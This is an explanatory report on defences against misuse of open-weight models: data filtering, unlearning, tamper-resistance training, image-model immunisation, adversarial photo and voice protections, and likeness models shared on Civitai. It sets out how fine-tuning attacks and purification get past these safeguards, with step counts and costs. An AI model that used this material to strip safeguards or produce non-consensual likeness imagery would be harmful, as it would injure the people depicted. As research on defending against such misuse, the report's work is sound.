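A company that sells fine-tuning can refuse a job, but the developer of an open-weight model never sees the jobs that people run on their own computers. The developer can act only before release, by choosing the training data and adjusting the model's weights. Some researchers are trying to build models that stay harmless when someone trains them further, a property they call tamper resistance. Most of this work concerns language models that might help with weapons or hacking. The main studies of image models test objects, painting styles and nudity, but not faces.

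### The goal as a formula

Call the released weights θ. An attacker chooses some data and a training method, runs up to k steps of training, and ends up with new weights a(θ). Three scores matter. H measures how well the attacker's new weights do the harmful task, U how well the released weights do ordinary work, and T how well they do after someone has tuned them for a permitted purpose. The developer wants to choose θ so as to

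minimise max H(a(θ)), taken over all attacks a of at most k steps,

while keeping U(θ) ≥ U(θ₀) − ε and T(θ) ≥ T(θ₀) − δ

θ₀ is the weights the developer would have released without any protection, and ε and δ are the losses of quality the developer will accept. The formula takes the maximum because an attacker can try many settings and keep the best result, so a defence that stops 39 attempts out of 40 has failed. The two conditions rule out useless solutions, such as a file of random numbers, which resists every attack, or a model that can't learn anything new, which resists all fine-tuning, including the kind that a patient or a novelist wants.

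The number of training steps is only a rough measure of the effort an attack takes. One step may process a single picture or tens of thousands of words, and the attacker also needs data and some skill. If an unprotected model of similar quality is available, attackers can start from that instead, so the relevant measure is the effort needed to fine-tune the unprotected model.

### Leaving the data out

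A developer can try to keep a model from ever learning a harmful ability by filtering its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* for biology that bears on weapons. They first searched every training document for terms from a blocklist, and passed the more than 90 percent that contained fewer than two. A small classifier, trained on expert-labelled examples, could then decide which of the remaining documents to remove. For the main stage of training, the researchers skipped the classifier and dropped every document with two or more blocklisted terms, 8.42 percent of the total. They then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens of the filtered data. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training.

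O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models by training them on the kind of text the filtering had removed. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. The researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

The attack was still cheap. At six FLOP per parameter for each token, it comes to

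6 × 6,900,000,000 × 300,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP

A data-centre card that sustains 400 trillion FLOP per second would finish the attack in about nine hours and cost roughly $26 at $3 an hour. The attackers used about 1/1,800 of the tokens used in the original training. The experiment shows that a filtered model can withstand retraining on a small budget, but not whether it would withstand a larger one.

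Filtering also didn't stop the models from answering questions about the missing subject when the relevant text was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues added other defences against this, but none of the combinations they tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the text.

Results elsewhere are mixed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) finds that filtering works best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering. It does little to prevent simple tendencies, such as a toxic tone, or to remove narrow topics. One attempt to apply filtering to OpenAI's open-weight language model was ineffective. The review reaches no conclusion about nudity, which is neither a field of science nor a tone.

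### Unlearning a concept

Filtering has to happen before an expensive training run, so developers would prefer to remove an ability from a finished model. For image models, a common method retrains the model to ignore the name of the concept. It uses a loss of the form

L = ‖ε_θ(z_t, t, c′) − ε_θ₀(z_t, t, ∅)‖²

where c′ is a caption that names the concept, ∅ is an empty caption, and θ₀ stands for the original weights. The loss is small when the model treats "a parachute" as if the user had typed nothing, so it draws something else.

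In *IMMA*, Zheng and Yeh (2023) tested how long such erasure lasts. They used models from which an unlearning method had erased one of ten kinds of object. A classifier detected the erased object in an average of 1.3 percent of 500 generated pictures. After three passes of adapter training on 20 pictures, the average rose to 45.5 percent.

Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025), in *GIFT*, explain such failures with an inequality from information theory. Let x be a picture and caption of the harmful concept, z the numbers inside the network as it processes them, and y the output. Then

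I(x; z) ≥ I(x; y)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The output can't contain more information about the concept than the inner layers do, but the inner layers can contain much more than the output shows. Unlearning reduces the right-hand side and may leave the left-hand side alone. A little fine-tuning then reconnects what is still inside.

Language models behave similarly. Casper and colleagues report that attackers have repeatedly undone the leading unlearning methods within dozens of steps. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, conclude that unlearning tends to hide dangerous knowledge rather than remove it, and rank data filtering among the most durable defences. The consultancy Concordia AI produced the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models and so has an interest in showing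 that open release can be safe.

### Rehearsing the attack

Retraining a model can undo ordinary unlearning, but a developer can account for this when designing the method. TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), the best-known method of this kind for language models, repeats four steps.

1. It copies the current weights and trains the copy on harmful data, as an attacker would.
2. It measures how well the attacked copy now does the harmful task.
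3. It adjusts the original weights in the direction that would have made the attacked copy do worse.
4. It adjusts them again to preserve ordinary abilities, then starts over with another attack.

The procedure follows the formula closely, except that it can't take the maximum over every possible attack. Simulating each attack takes computing time, so developers simulate only short attacks of a few kinds. Casper and colleagues point out that all the methods in this family train against a narrow class of attacks, and suggest that training against more varied attacks might protect against more of them.

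Hossain and colleagues ran the most systematic test so far. They applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight language models, trying 40 settings for each pair of model and attack. They scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full and convincing help. An attack counted only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test, because an incompetent model isn't much use to an attacker. They pushed all 21 models above 0.74.

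Five of the 21 models were versions of a single model with a published defence built in. The TAR version did best, with a worst-case score of 0.76, compared with 0.88 for the unprotected original. But it scored only 0.18 on the knowledge test before any attack, while the original scored about 0.45. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, and some came from answers in the wrong format. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR to three models themselves, it lowered the average score under malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one and had no effect on the other two.

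Defences did better against a weak attacker. In one test, Hossain and colleagues allowed at most 64 training steps and made only 2 percent of the attacker's data harmful. Booster, a later method that also prepares a model for harmful training, cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only to 0.41 on another. Against an attack of normal strength, no setting of Booster or of a TAR variant brought the score below 0.82.

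These experiments measured whether a model keeps refusing, so they don't test models that never learned the subject, such as those of O'Brien and colleagues. They also show why developers' claims need outside checks. According to Casper and colleagues, papers that propose a defence often report that it resists thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but when other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best ones last several hundred training steps.

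### Immunising an image model

Zheng and Yeh applied the idea of a rehearsed attack to image models and called it immunisation. Their method, IMMA, looks for starting weights from which even the best adapter turns out badly:

max over θ of L(x_I, c′; θ, φ*), where φ* = the φ that minimises L(x_A, c′; θ, φ)

L is the ordinary loss for training on a new subject, and φ stands for the weights that the attacker trains, such as an adapter. The inner problem trains φ on some pictures of the forbidden concept, x_A. The outer problem then changes θ so that the model with the trained φ fails on other pictures of the same concept, x_I. Solving the inner problem fully at every round would take too long, so IMMA runs a single training step, carries φ over to the next round, and changes only the layers that link the caption to the picture. Zheng and Yeh also tried raising the loss directly, without the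 inner problem, but this damaged the model's performance on other subjects too.

IMMA worked well on the erased objects. After adapter training, the classifier found the forbidden object in 2.2 percent of pictures, compared with 45.5 percent without immunisation. But the models' success rate at drawing the other nine kinds of object also fell sharply, from 70.6 to 49.3 percent. IMMA helped less with nudity. After retraining on 50 pictures, an erased model produced 60 percent less detected nudity than the original model, and an erased model with IMMA produced 80 percent less.

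The experiment closest to training a likeness model used ten specific subjects, including a car, a purse and a castle, with four to six photos of each. Zheng and Yeh compared how closely pictures from adapted models resembled the real subjects, with and without immunisation. On one of their two measures, immunisation reduced the resemblance by an average of 37 percent for Textual Inversion, 28 percent for DreamBooth with an adapter, and 12 percent for full DreamBooth. With full DreamBooth, the immunised model reproduced two of the ten subjects more accurately than the unprotected one did. The researchers had immunised each model with photos of the same subject that the attacker would later use.

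Abdalla and colleagues designed GIFT to reduce the damage to other subjects. It alternates between ordinary training on safe pictures, which preserves the model's general ability, and updates that raise the loss on the forbidden concept. The latter also push the network's inner layers towards random noise when they process that concept, which addresses the information that unlearning leaves behind. GIFT doesn't simulate a particular attack, so the developer needn't guess which training method an attacker will choose.

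Abdalla and colleagues tested the defence on an older version of Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's open-weight image model, with 26 objects, ten painting styles and a set of pornographic pictures. Kamachee and colleagues summarise the results as resistance to up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on sexual content. That was the longest run Abdalla and colleagues show, so it is unclear how much longer the defence would hold. They also had only 40 pornographic pictures to divide between the defence and the attack, and a real attacker could collect far more.

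The results for painting styles were weaker. GIFT blocked Van Gogh's style completely until about step 600. After that, the model began to produce paintings much like those in the attacker's training set, but it couldn't paint a cat in that style when asked. If a face behaved the same way, an attacker would get near-copies of the source photos and have trouble putting the person in a new scene. Neither study tested a human face, so we can't assume that it would.

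IMMA and GIFT were designed for one concept at a time. *Multi-concept Model Immunization through Differentiable Model Merging* (2024) extends immunisation to a set of concepts, again without knowing the attacker's training method. The developer still has to list the concepts before release.

### Why faces are harder

A useful image model has to be able to draw people, and it then needs very little extra information to draw a particular person. A few hundred numbers from a face encoder are enough for a recognisable portrait. By contrast, the filtered language models of O'Brien and colleagues lacked an entire subject, and an attacker had to train them on millions of words to restore it. To create the same gap for faces, a developer would have to remove all people from the training pictures.

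A second difficulty arises when one person has refused to let anyone train a model on their face and another has agreed. In the formula, H then measures how well an attacker can learn the first face, and T how well an honest user can learn the second. Photos don't show consent, so any change to the weights that makes new faces hard to learn lowers both scores. The developer can't stop the attacker without also hindering the honest user, unless they know in advance whom to protect or block something other than the face.

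| What the developer blocks | What the developer needs before release | What honest users lose | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed people | Photos of each person | Little, if the list is short | Target anyone who isn't on the list |
| All new faces | A large and varied set of faces | Portraits of themselves, their families and consenting actors | Use an older model, or one that copies a photo |
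| Nudity | A reliable way to recognise it | Some art, medical pictures and consensual adult content | Impersonate people in other ways, or train nudity back in |

Like the lists that companies use for screening, a list of protected faces would leave out most private people, who would have to give their photos to every developer to be protected. Nor could anyone be added to the list in copies of a model that people had already downloaded, so those copies wouldn't protect people who became targets later. The list would also have to grow without ruining the model, and IMMA's losses came from blocking just one concept.

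Blocking all new faces would protect people whom nobody had thought to list. It would also stop everyone with a legitimate reason to train on a face, and they would probably choose another model. *IDDM* (2026) is more selective. It lets people train a model on their own face but makes the resulting pictures hard for face-recognition systems to match to them. That helps someone who wants to post AI portraits without being tracked. The protection works only if the defender controls the training, because an attacker with a downloaded model would leave it out.

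Resistance to training also doesn't stop reference conditioning, where the model works from a photo supplied as input. O'Brien and colleagues found that a model with no knowledge of a subject could still use a text about it when given one. Similarly, a model that can't learn a face from training might still copy one from a photo. A defence that made the model unable to copy faces from its input would also disable ordinary photo editing.

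Removing nudity looks more promising because it doesn't require a decision about whose face to protect. To make a sexual image of a real person, the model must combine their likeness with a naked body, so a face adapter alone won't produce the image if the model can't draw the body. The developer can define nudity in advance, collect examples of it, and measure whether the filter works. Removing nudity addresses the most common kind of abuse, but it doesn't prevent other forgeries, such as a photo of a clothed person taking a bribe.

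One person can undermine this approach for everyone by restoring the missing ability and sharing the retrained model. Someone working alone has to teach a filtered model to draw nudity and then add a face, but anyone who starts from the shared model only has to add the face. Kamachee and colleagues, citing *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025), accept that enough fine-tuning can always teach a filtered model to produce sexual images. The protection filtering gives therefore depends partly on whether model-sharing sites allow the retrained versions.

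### What happened to Stable Diffusion

Stability AI's releases come close to a natural experiment. The company trained the first versions of Stable Diffusion, released between August and October 2022, on weakly filtered web images that included pornography. For version 2.0, released that November, it removed adult content with an automatic filter. Users complained. Kamachee and colleagues think the company went back to training on sexual content for its next major model, SDXL, released in July 2023, although SDXL's technical report doesn't describe that part of the data.

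They counted the fine-tuned versions of each model on the largest sharing site and compared how many were tagged as sexual with how many were not. The last column of the table is derived from their figures.

| Base model | Sexual content in the training data | Sexual fine-tuned versions | Ratio of sexual to other versions | Other versions (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | Included | 37,075 | 0.49 | About 75,700 |
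| Stable Diffusion 2.x | Filtered out | 186 | 0.20 | About 930 |
| SDXL | Not disclosed | 19,015 | 0.69 | About 27,600 |

Searches for sexual pictures showed the same pattern. Three search terms returned at least 179,345 results for the first versions, at least 300,000 for SDXL, and 128 for version 2.x.

After filtering, the ratio of sexual fine-tuned versions to other versions fell from 0.49 to 0.20, a factor of roughly two and a half. The number of sexual versions fell by a factor of about 200, but most of that drop was not specific to sexual content. The number of other versions also fell, by a factor of about 80, because hardly anyone adopted version 2.x for any purpose.

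It is hard to say how much of the wider collapse the filter caused. Some users wrote that the community had abandoned version 2.x because it couldn't produce sexual images, and if they were right, the filter also caused much of the fall in ordinary use. Others complained that it was also poor at depicting celebrities and imitating artists' styles. Kamachee and colleagues mention changes in the model's architecture and in the community's preferences as other possible causes. The first versions remained available, so people who wanted sexual images had no reason to spend time retraining the new one. If every good model had been filtered, more of them might have tried retraining one. The counts also cover all sexual content, most of which may not show real people.

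The comparison does support the modest conclusion that hobbyists didn't turn version 2.x into a popular tool for sexual images, even though cheap fine-tuning was available to everyone for years. The developer lost its users' goodwill in achieving this, which helps explain why other companies haven't rushed to copy its approach.

A developer can also report a filter that has little effect. Kamachee and colleagues identified the open video model most widely used for sexual content. Its developer had reported, in one sentence, that it scored all its training data for such material and filtered it. The developer didn't explain where it set the threshold, and it didn't reply when the researchers asked for details.

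### Minutes and tens of dollars

Casper and colleagues doubt that tamper resistance can be made strong enough to matter. Even if a model withstands thousands of fine-tuning steps, they write, running those steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They add that difficulty getting suitable training data might slow attackers, but that nobody knows by how much. Data on dangerous biology may be rare, but the data needed to reproduce a person's face is a folder of holiday photos.

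Image models cost even less to retrain. On a home computer, 1,000 steps of adapter training use a few cents' worth of electricity, so even 10,000 steps would cost less than a dollar and take an afternoon. A defence that only lengthens training won't stop anyone willing to leave the computer on. To be of much use, it has to make training fail in ways that take skill to diagnose, or leave the attacker with a model that produces poor pictures.

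Kamachee and colleagues reply that many of the people who make such images are teenagers with little technical skill, and that a safeguard can deter them even if an expert could remove it. A student who wants to humiliate a classmate may give up after one failed attempt. This argument is reasonable for people who have to remove the safeguard themselves, but weaker when they can download a model with the safeguard already removed. Tse and colleagues warn that a skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the altered version for ordinary users to run.

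The disagreement is partly within one group of researchers. Stephen Casper of MIT is an author of the filtering study, the review with the sceptical estimate, the benchmark by Hossain and colleagues, and the paper on video deepfakes. All four recommend safeguards to make misuse harder, without promising that any will hold. Because they share an author, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent works would be.

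### What developers disclose

Developers of open models publish very little about any of this. Kamachee and colleagues read the English-language documentation of ten popular families of open video models and wrote to all the developers, but only one replied.

| Safeguard against sexual misuse | Developers that reported it, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Filtering sexual content from training data | 2, one of them only by email |
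| Unlearning or tamper resistance | 0 |
| Testing the model's ability to make sexual content | 2, one of them only by email |
| Testing it after harmful fine-tuning | 0 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 |
| A licence term against non-consensual intimate images | 5 |

The most common measure was a licence term, though a developer cannot enforce it against someone who runs the model in private. The developer that answered the email said it had filtered its data and tested the model, but did not explain how.

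Casper and colleagues looked at a wider set of safeguards in two groups of models: the most downloaded language model from each of ten organisations, and six image and video models that other researchers had linked to deepfakes. Six of the ten reports on language models mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind. Two of the six reports on image and video models did too, but in no more than three sentences each. None of the 16 reports mentioned training for tamper resistance, and only OpenAI reported having fine-tuned its own open-weight model as an attacker would before releasing it. Companies may have used safeguards they didn't report, and describing safeguards invites criticism. But without such reports, outsiders can't tell whether a safeguard failed or was never tried.

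Practice may be changing for the most capable language models. Casper and colleagues found no mention of any of the five safeguards in Z.AI's 2025 model report. In a 2026 framework that Z.AI helped write, Tse and colleagues treat testing under hostile fine-tuning as necessary before open release. They also report that Z.AI let selected security partners examine its GLM-5.3 model first and published the weights only after the safety tests were complete. The framework's red lines, the results that should stop a release, concern cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, mass manipulation and loss of control over AI, but none covers sexual images of real people.

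## Altering photos so that models learn the wrong face

People can alter photos of themselves before posting them, even though they can't choose which base models exist or how companies screen their customers. Researchers have developed ways to add a protective perturbation, a change that viewers barely notice but that prevents a model trained on the photo from learning the face. Similar tools exist for voices.

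A digital photo stores each pixel as three values from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. Most of the methods below change each value by at most 12 or 13, about 5 percent of the range. The defender calculates which changes within that limit would most disrupt training.

### A training run inside the calculation

Van Le, Phung and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-DreamBooth*, wrote the goal as one problem inside another. Let x_i be the person's original photos and δ_i the change to each one. The defender looks for the changes that

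maximise Σ L(θ\*, x_i), with no value in any δ_i larger than η,

where θ\* = the θ that minimises Σ L_DB(θ, x_i + δ_i)

The second line describes the attacker, who runs DreamBooth training on the altered photos, producing the weights θ\*. L_DB is the DreamBooth loss, including the term that preserves how the model depicts other people. The first line describes the defender, who tries to maximize L, the trained model's error in predicting the noise in the original photos. The limit η was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

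Finding the best alterations exactly would take far too long, because every change to the photos changes the result of training, and one training run took 15 minutes on a data-centre GPU. Van Le and colleagues therefore approximated the solution by repeating three short steps with a stand-in for the attacker's model.

1. They copied the stand-in and briefly trained the copy on other, unaltered photos of the person.
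2. They adjusted the altered photos in the direction that raised the copy's loss, and cut back any change that exceeded the limit.
3. They briefly trained the stand-in itself on the newly altered photos.

This took about five minutes. The method resembles the simulated attacks that developers use to protect open models, except that the defender adjusts the photos instead of the model's weights.

In a test on 50 people with four photos each, the average face-recognition similarity between the generated pictures and the real person fell from 0.63 to 0.33. The share of pictures without a detectable face rose from 7 to 63 percent. On a second photo collection, similarity fell only from 0.68 to 0.50. Forty people also looked at sets of six generated pictures and counted those that showed the right person. The average count fell from 3.70 to 1.16.

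Larger changes to a photo protect better but are easier to see. When the change was limited to 0.01, similarity was still 0.58. Raising the limit to 0.15 reduced similarity to 0.15, but the photos looked worse.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

In their November 2026 work on image protection, Park and colleagues try to make every altered photo mislead the model in the same way. When the base model predicts the noise in an altered photo, its prediction misses the real noise by some error, r. The defender picks one unrelated image, calculates the model's average error on it, r_t, and then alters each photo to maximise

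⟨r, r_t⟩ / ‖r_t‖

which is the part of the photo's error that points in the direction of r_t. Errors that differ from photo to photo don't add up to a consistent mistake during training. If all the photos share one error, the model learns it and repeats it in its own pictures.

Park and colleagues tested this explanation with a score that multiplies similarity by the share of pictures with a detectable face. Without protection, the score was 0.406. Making the errors as large as possible in any direction lowered it only to 0.346, while pushing them in the shared direction lowered it to 0.069, even though the errors were slightly smaller. The choice of direction also matters, since similarity hardly fell when Van Le and colleagues steered all the photos towards one target image.

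The newer method is also much faster. Earlier methods that calculate each photo's change separately took between 4 seconds and 28 minutes per photo. Park and colleagues trained a network once to produce the changes, and it then needed about one second per photo on a consumer graphics card.

In *Location Matters*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) alter only 5 percent of a photo's pixels. An image model's encoder describes each part of a photo with an average value and a spread around it. They search for the pixels and pixel values that most enlarge this spread, so the model trains on an unreliable version of the face. When they picked the pixels at random, similarity stayed at 0.68, close to the score for unprotected photos.

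Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Anti-Aesthetics*, add two models that rate pictures roughly as people would, one for the whole picture and one for the face. They then favour changes to a photo that lead a model trained on it to produce badly rated pictures. This took about eight minutes and 30 gigabytes of graphics memory, more than most home computers have.

| Method | Largest change to a pixel value | Similarity, unprotected → protected | Protected photos on other models |
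|---|---|---|---|
| Van Le and colleagues | 5% of the range | 0.63 → 0.33 | 0.27 to 0.31 on closely related models |
| Wang and colleagues | 5% | 0.50 → 0.12 | 0.34 and 0.38 on two newer models |
| Yang and colleagues | 5%, in one pixel out of 20 | 0.71 → 0.08 | 0.03 on a related model, 0.56 on a newer one |
| Park and colleagues | 4.7% | 0.45 → 0.11 | Combined score of 0.08 on a related model, 0.46 on a newer one |

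The studies used different people and scoring rules, so the table doesn't rank the methods. But in every study that tried a newer model, protection was much weaker on that model. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the newer models use a different kind of network from the one they designed the changes for.

Park and colleagues' results show how much a change of model can matter. On the newer 2023 model, their method lowered the combined score from 0.662 for unprotected people to 0.461. That is still higher than the 0.406 for unprotected people on the older model. Five earlier methods gave no protection on the newer model.

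Protection can also depend on how the attacker copies the face. The method of Yang and colleagues was weaker against adapters, the format of most likeness models, where it left a similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.07 against full DreamBooth training. It has no effect on systems that copy a face without training, by passing a photo through a separate encoder. *No Way To Steal My Face* (2026) describes a protection against face encoders, so someone worried about both training and encoders would need a change to the photo that works against both.

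Ye, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Protections for Diffusion Personalization*, compared eight methods on photos of 50 people and found that none was best overall. Averages also don't show how much the results varied from person to person, which they attribute largely to the photos. They measured the quality of the generated pictures rather than their likeness to the person, so actual protection may vary more or less than these results. Someone who protects an album has no easy way to find out whether the protection worked.

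### Parallel tools for voices

Voice recordings can be protected in a similar way. *Silence-the-Mimic* (2026) alters a recording before publication so that speaker-recognition software will reject any speech cloned from it. The change has to be unobtrusive and leave the recording usable.

The benchmark *RVCBench* (2026) covers four earlier tools: SafeSpeech, SPEC, POP and Enkidu. The first three calculate their changes against a stand-in speech model, while Enkidu creates one pattern per speaker and applies it to all of that person's recordings. For comparison, it also includes random noise at about 3 percent of the maximum signal, similar in level to the calculated changes.

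Standard audio processing can greatly weaken inaudible changes to a recording, according to *SceneGuard* (2025). It instead adds audible background sound that fits the scene, such as street noise behind someone speaking outdoors. This sound should be harder to remove without damaging the speech. It also makes the recording noisier, which may be fine for a casual video but not for a song or an audiobook.

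In *De-AntiFake*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the first systematic test of voice protections against attackers who try to remove them. Existing removal methods neutralised a considerable part of the protection but left distortions that worsened the clones. The researchers then built a better removal method, so the remaining protection may not last.

### What happens when someone processes the photo

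Apps and websites usually process photos for display and storage, which often removes the protective changes. Attackers can also try to remove them deliberately, which researchers call purification, and this often succeeds too.

After most kinds of ordinary processing, the similarity score for Yang and colleagues' method rose from 0.09 to between 0.64 and 0.67, compared with 0.67 for unprotected photos. Park and colleagues' method held up better because they had included some light processing in its training. Its combined score rose from 0.07 to between 0.12 and 0.22, still well below the unprotected level. Stronger purification removed nearly all the protection from every method tested.

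Some developers report better results, but some of them judge by picture quality rather than likeness. Van Le and colleagues write that processing weakens their defence only slightly, and point to the poor quality of the generated pictures. In the same test, however, similarity rose from 0.33 to between 0.42 and 0.59, most of the way back to 0.63 in the worst case. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) also bases its claim of robustness on picture quality. A poor-quality picture can still show a recognisable person, and may be enough to humiliate them. *No Way To Steal My Face* reports that its protection stayed about the same after fairly strong distortions, which would be more encouraging if an outside group repeated the test and confirmed the result.

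Outside groups have mostly found that these tools do not protect images reliably. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested Anti-DreamBooth and two tools for artists, Glaze and Mist. They trained models on protected works by ten artists and asked online workers to compare the results with pictures from models trained on unprotected works. Simple methods got around all three tools. Even without those methods, Glaze's protection weakened noticeably when the researchers used an ordinary training program that differed slightly from the one its developers had tested. The study covered painting styles, not faces, so it is only indirect evidence about likeness models.

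Sun, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?*, tested portrait protection against photo editing and talking-face video, not fine-tuning. They compared edits of protected portraits with edits of the same portraits without protection, on a scale where 1 means the same structure. For a defence designed with social networks in mind, the score rose from 0.51 to 0.88 after everyday processing, so the protection had largely stopped interfering with the edits. Another defence kept more of its effect, with the score rising only from 0.52 to 0.60. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, weakened all six protection schemes they tried, across eight case studies.

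### Unprotected photos and future models

Even if an alteration survived all processing, it would protect only the photos that carry it. Most adults already have unaltered photos online, and friends, schools and employers post more. An attacker needs only a handful of these to train a likeness model. *PersGuard* (2025), which proposes changing the base model instead, criticises photo protections for assuming that the defender supplies every picture the attacker uses.

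Two of the studies measured what happens when that assumption fails. They kept the training set at four photos and replaced protected ones with clean ones:

| Clean photos out of four | Similarity, Van Le and colleagues | Similarity, Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.117 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.290 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.390 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.426 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.498 |

One clean photo restored a third of the lost likeness in the first study and 45 percent in the second. Two restored about 70 percent in both. Yang and colleagues had a more hopeful result, with no detectable face in 69 percent of the generated pictures when half the photos were protected. But a forger can generate a hundred pictures and keep the best one, and someone who finds four clean photos doesn't need the protected ones.

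The attacker also has the advantage of acting after the user. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) made this argument in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, about tools that alter photos to confuse face-recognition systems. They describe a game in which, each round, the user alters and posts new photos and the attacker collects them. Once the attacker has downloaded a photo, the user can't change that copy, so the alteration has to work against every model built later. The attacker can study the tool and adapt to it, or wait for a better model.

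"Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition" argues that altering photos can't become an ordinary arms race, in which each side keeps answering the other. A stronger tool for altering photos protects only those posted from then on. If a new model can learn a face from the old photos, its owner can ignore the new ones, because a face changes slowly. Users also can't check whether the protection works, because they never see the model it is meant to fool.

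The researchers showed that new face-recognition models can defeat photo-altering tools within months of the tools' release. Fawkes, which has more than 500,000 downloads, came out in July 2020, and a model published in March 2021 defeated it. LowKey, a similar tool released in January 2021, failed against a recogniser the researchers built from an OpenAI model released the same month.

Fine-tuning a model on one person's face is a different task from imitating an artist's style, but in both cases the defender alters the images first and the attacker can respond later. After Hönig's group disclosed its results, Glaze's developers released a version that resisted those specific attacks. The update could help protect pictures that artists released afterward, but not copies that others had already collected.

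### Higher costs and false confidence

As with safeguards built into open models, supporters of these protections can argue that they may deter unskilled people even if an expert could defeat them. Such people are also unlikely to wait a year for a better model. The argument is fair when the protection is intact and the attacker uses a model it was made for. It is weaker when ordinary processing has already removed the protection, because the attacker then needs no skill and doesn't even need to know the protection was there.

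Van Le and colleagues suggest that clean photos would stop being a problem if all social media adopted their system with lawmakers' support. A platform could alter every upload, including photos that friends post, and could do so after its own processing. It could also alter old photos still on its servers, but not the copies people have already saved. At one second per photo, processing time no longer rules this out for a single album. Park and colleagues say they could train their network against stronger purification and several base models at once, but they don't know whether the resulting protection would last.

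The main worry about offering such tools now is that people will trust them too much. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point to careful users who would otherwise never have posted their photos. If these users post because they trust a tool and it later fails, they have less privacy than if it had never existed. None of these studies measured how many people behave this way, so the size of the harm is unknown. It probably depends on what users are promised. Fawkes was advertised as offering "strong protection", while Wang and colleagues state that their method doesn't guarantee the complete removal of a person's identity.

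## Removing models of real people from sharing sites

Once someone uploads an adapter trained on a real person to a model-sharing site, other people can generate that person's face without finding photos or training anything. Removing the adapter takes away that shortcut, but anyone with about 20 photos of the person can still train a replacement. Until May 2025, most public models of real people were on Civitai, the largest site for sharing image models.

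### Whom the public models depicted

Using Civitai's own data, Hawkins and colleagues counted 34,439 models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" by December 2024. Users had downloaded these models 14,908,183 times since the site opened in November 2022, an average of about 433 times each. The number of models was still rising quickly, with almost 2,400 uploaded in December alone.

The 100 most popular models accounted for about 10 percent of the downloads. Of these models, 97 depicted women, one a man, and two mixed groups.

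| Who the model depicted | Models in the top 100 | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| People in film and television | 46 | 585,740 |
| Musicians | 25 | 427,616 |
| Performers in adult films | 14 | 184,266 |
| Internet personalities | 13 | 144,416 |
| Mixed groups | 2 | 90,355 |

To study gender more widely, the researchers also searched Hugging Face, a general site for AI models. On both sites, they looked for image models whose names included one of two popular base-model families. They excluded models with few downloads, so their results describe models that people used. They read the names and descriptions of the remaining 15,349 and judged about 2,080 to be models of identifiable people. Of those, 96 percent depicted women.

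The "Celebrity" tag is only a rough guide to whom the models depicted. More than 1,000 also had an Instagram tag, and one depicted somebody with fewer than 10,000 followers there. The tags are an even weaker guide to the models' purpose. Uploaders tagged 4,998 of the models "sexy" and only 77 "nude", but Civitai banned sexual images of real people at the time, which gave uploaders good reason to avoid explicit words. The census also misses every likeness model that its uploader tagged as something else.

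A second count, in Wagner and Cetinic's *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025), was close to the first. In January 2025, 33,804 adapters on Civitai, about 15 percent of the total, had a "person of interest" flag. Wagner and Cetinic extracted names from the adapters' titles, had three language models identify each person, and kept only the cases where the models agreed. This left 8,243 different people. The true number was probably higher, because language models can identify only people with a public record.

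A small group of users did most of the uploading. The models in the census came from 2,804 accounts, one of which had uploaded 975. About half of the accounts (1,397) had uploaded one model each, and the rest had uploaded about 96 percent of the total. Hawkins and colleagues suggest banning prolific uploaders. That would quickly reduce the number of models, at least until the users opened new accounts, but it could miss some of the most personal cases, because someone with a grudge against one person needs only one model.

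### Paid requests

Civitai also let users commission models. A user posted a "bounty" that described what they wanted and offered a reward in Buzz, the site's virtual currency, and other users competed to fulfil the request. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) examined 4,847 public requests posted between 15 October 2023 and 30 January 2025 and found that 323 of them, or 6.7 percent, were for a real person. Of those, 289 were for women and 31 for men.

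Most of these customers wanted a reusable tool rather than a finished picture. Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn authorities stepping in* reports that 86 percent of the requests for real people involved adapters. The subjects were mainly actors and other public figures, but 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* describes at least one request for a private person with no significant online presence.

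The count of 323 may be too low. Ghosh and colleagues used a language model to find the requests and then checked its selections by hand. Because the model would not process explicit pictures, they gave it only the titles and descriptions of adult requests. It would have missed any adult request that identified the person only through a photo.

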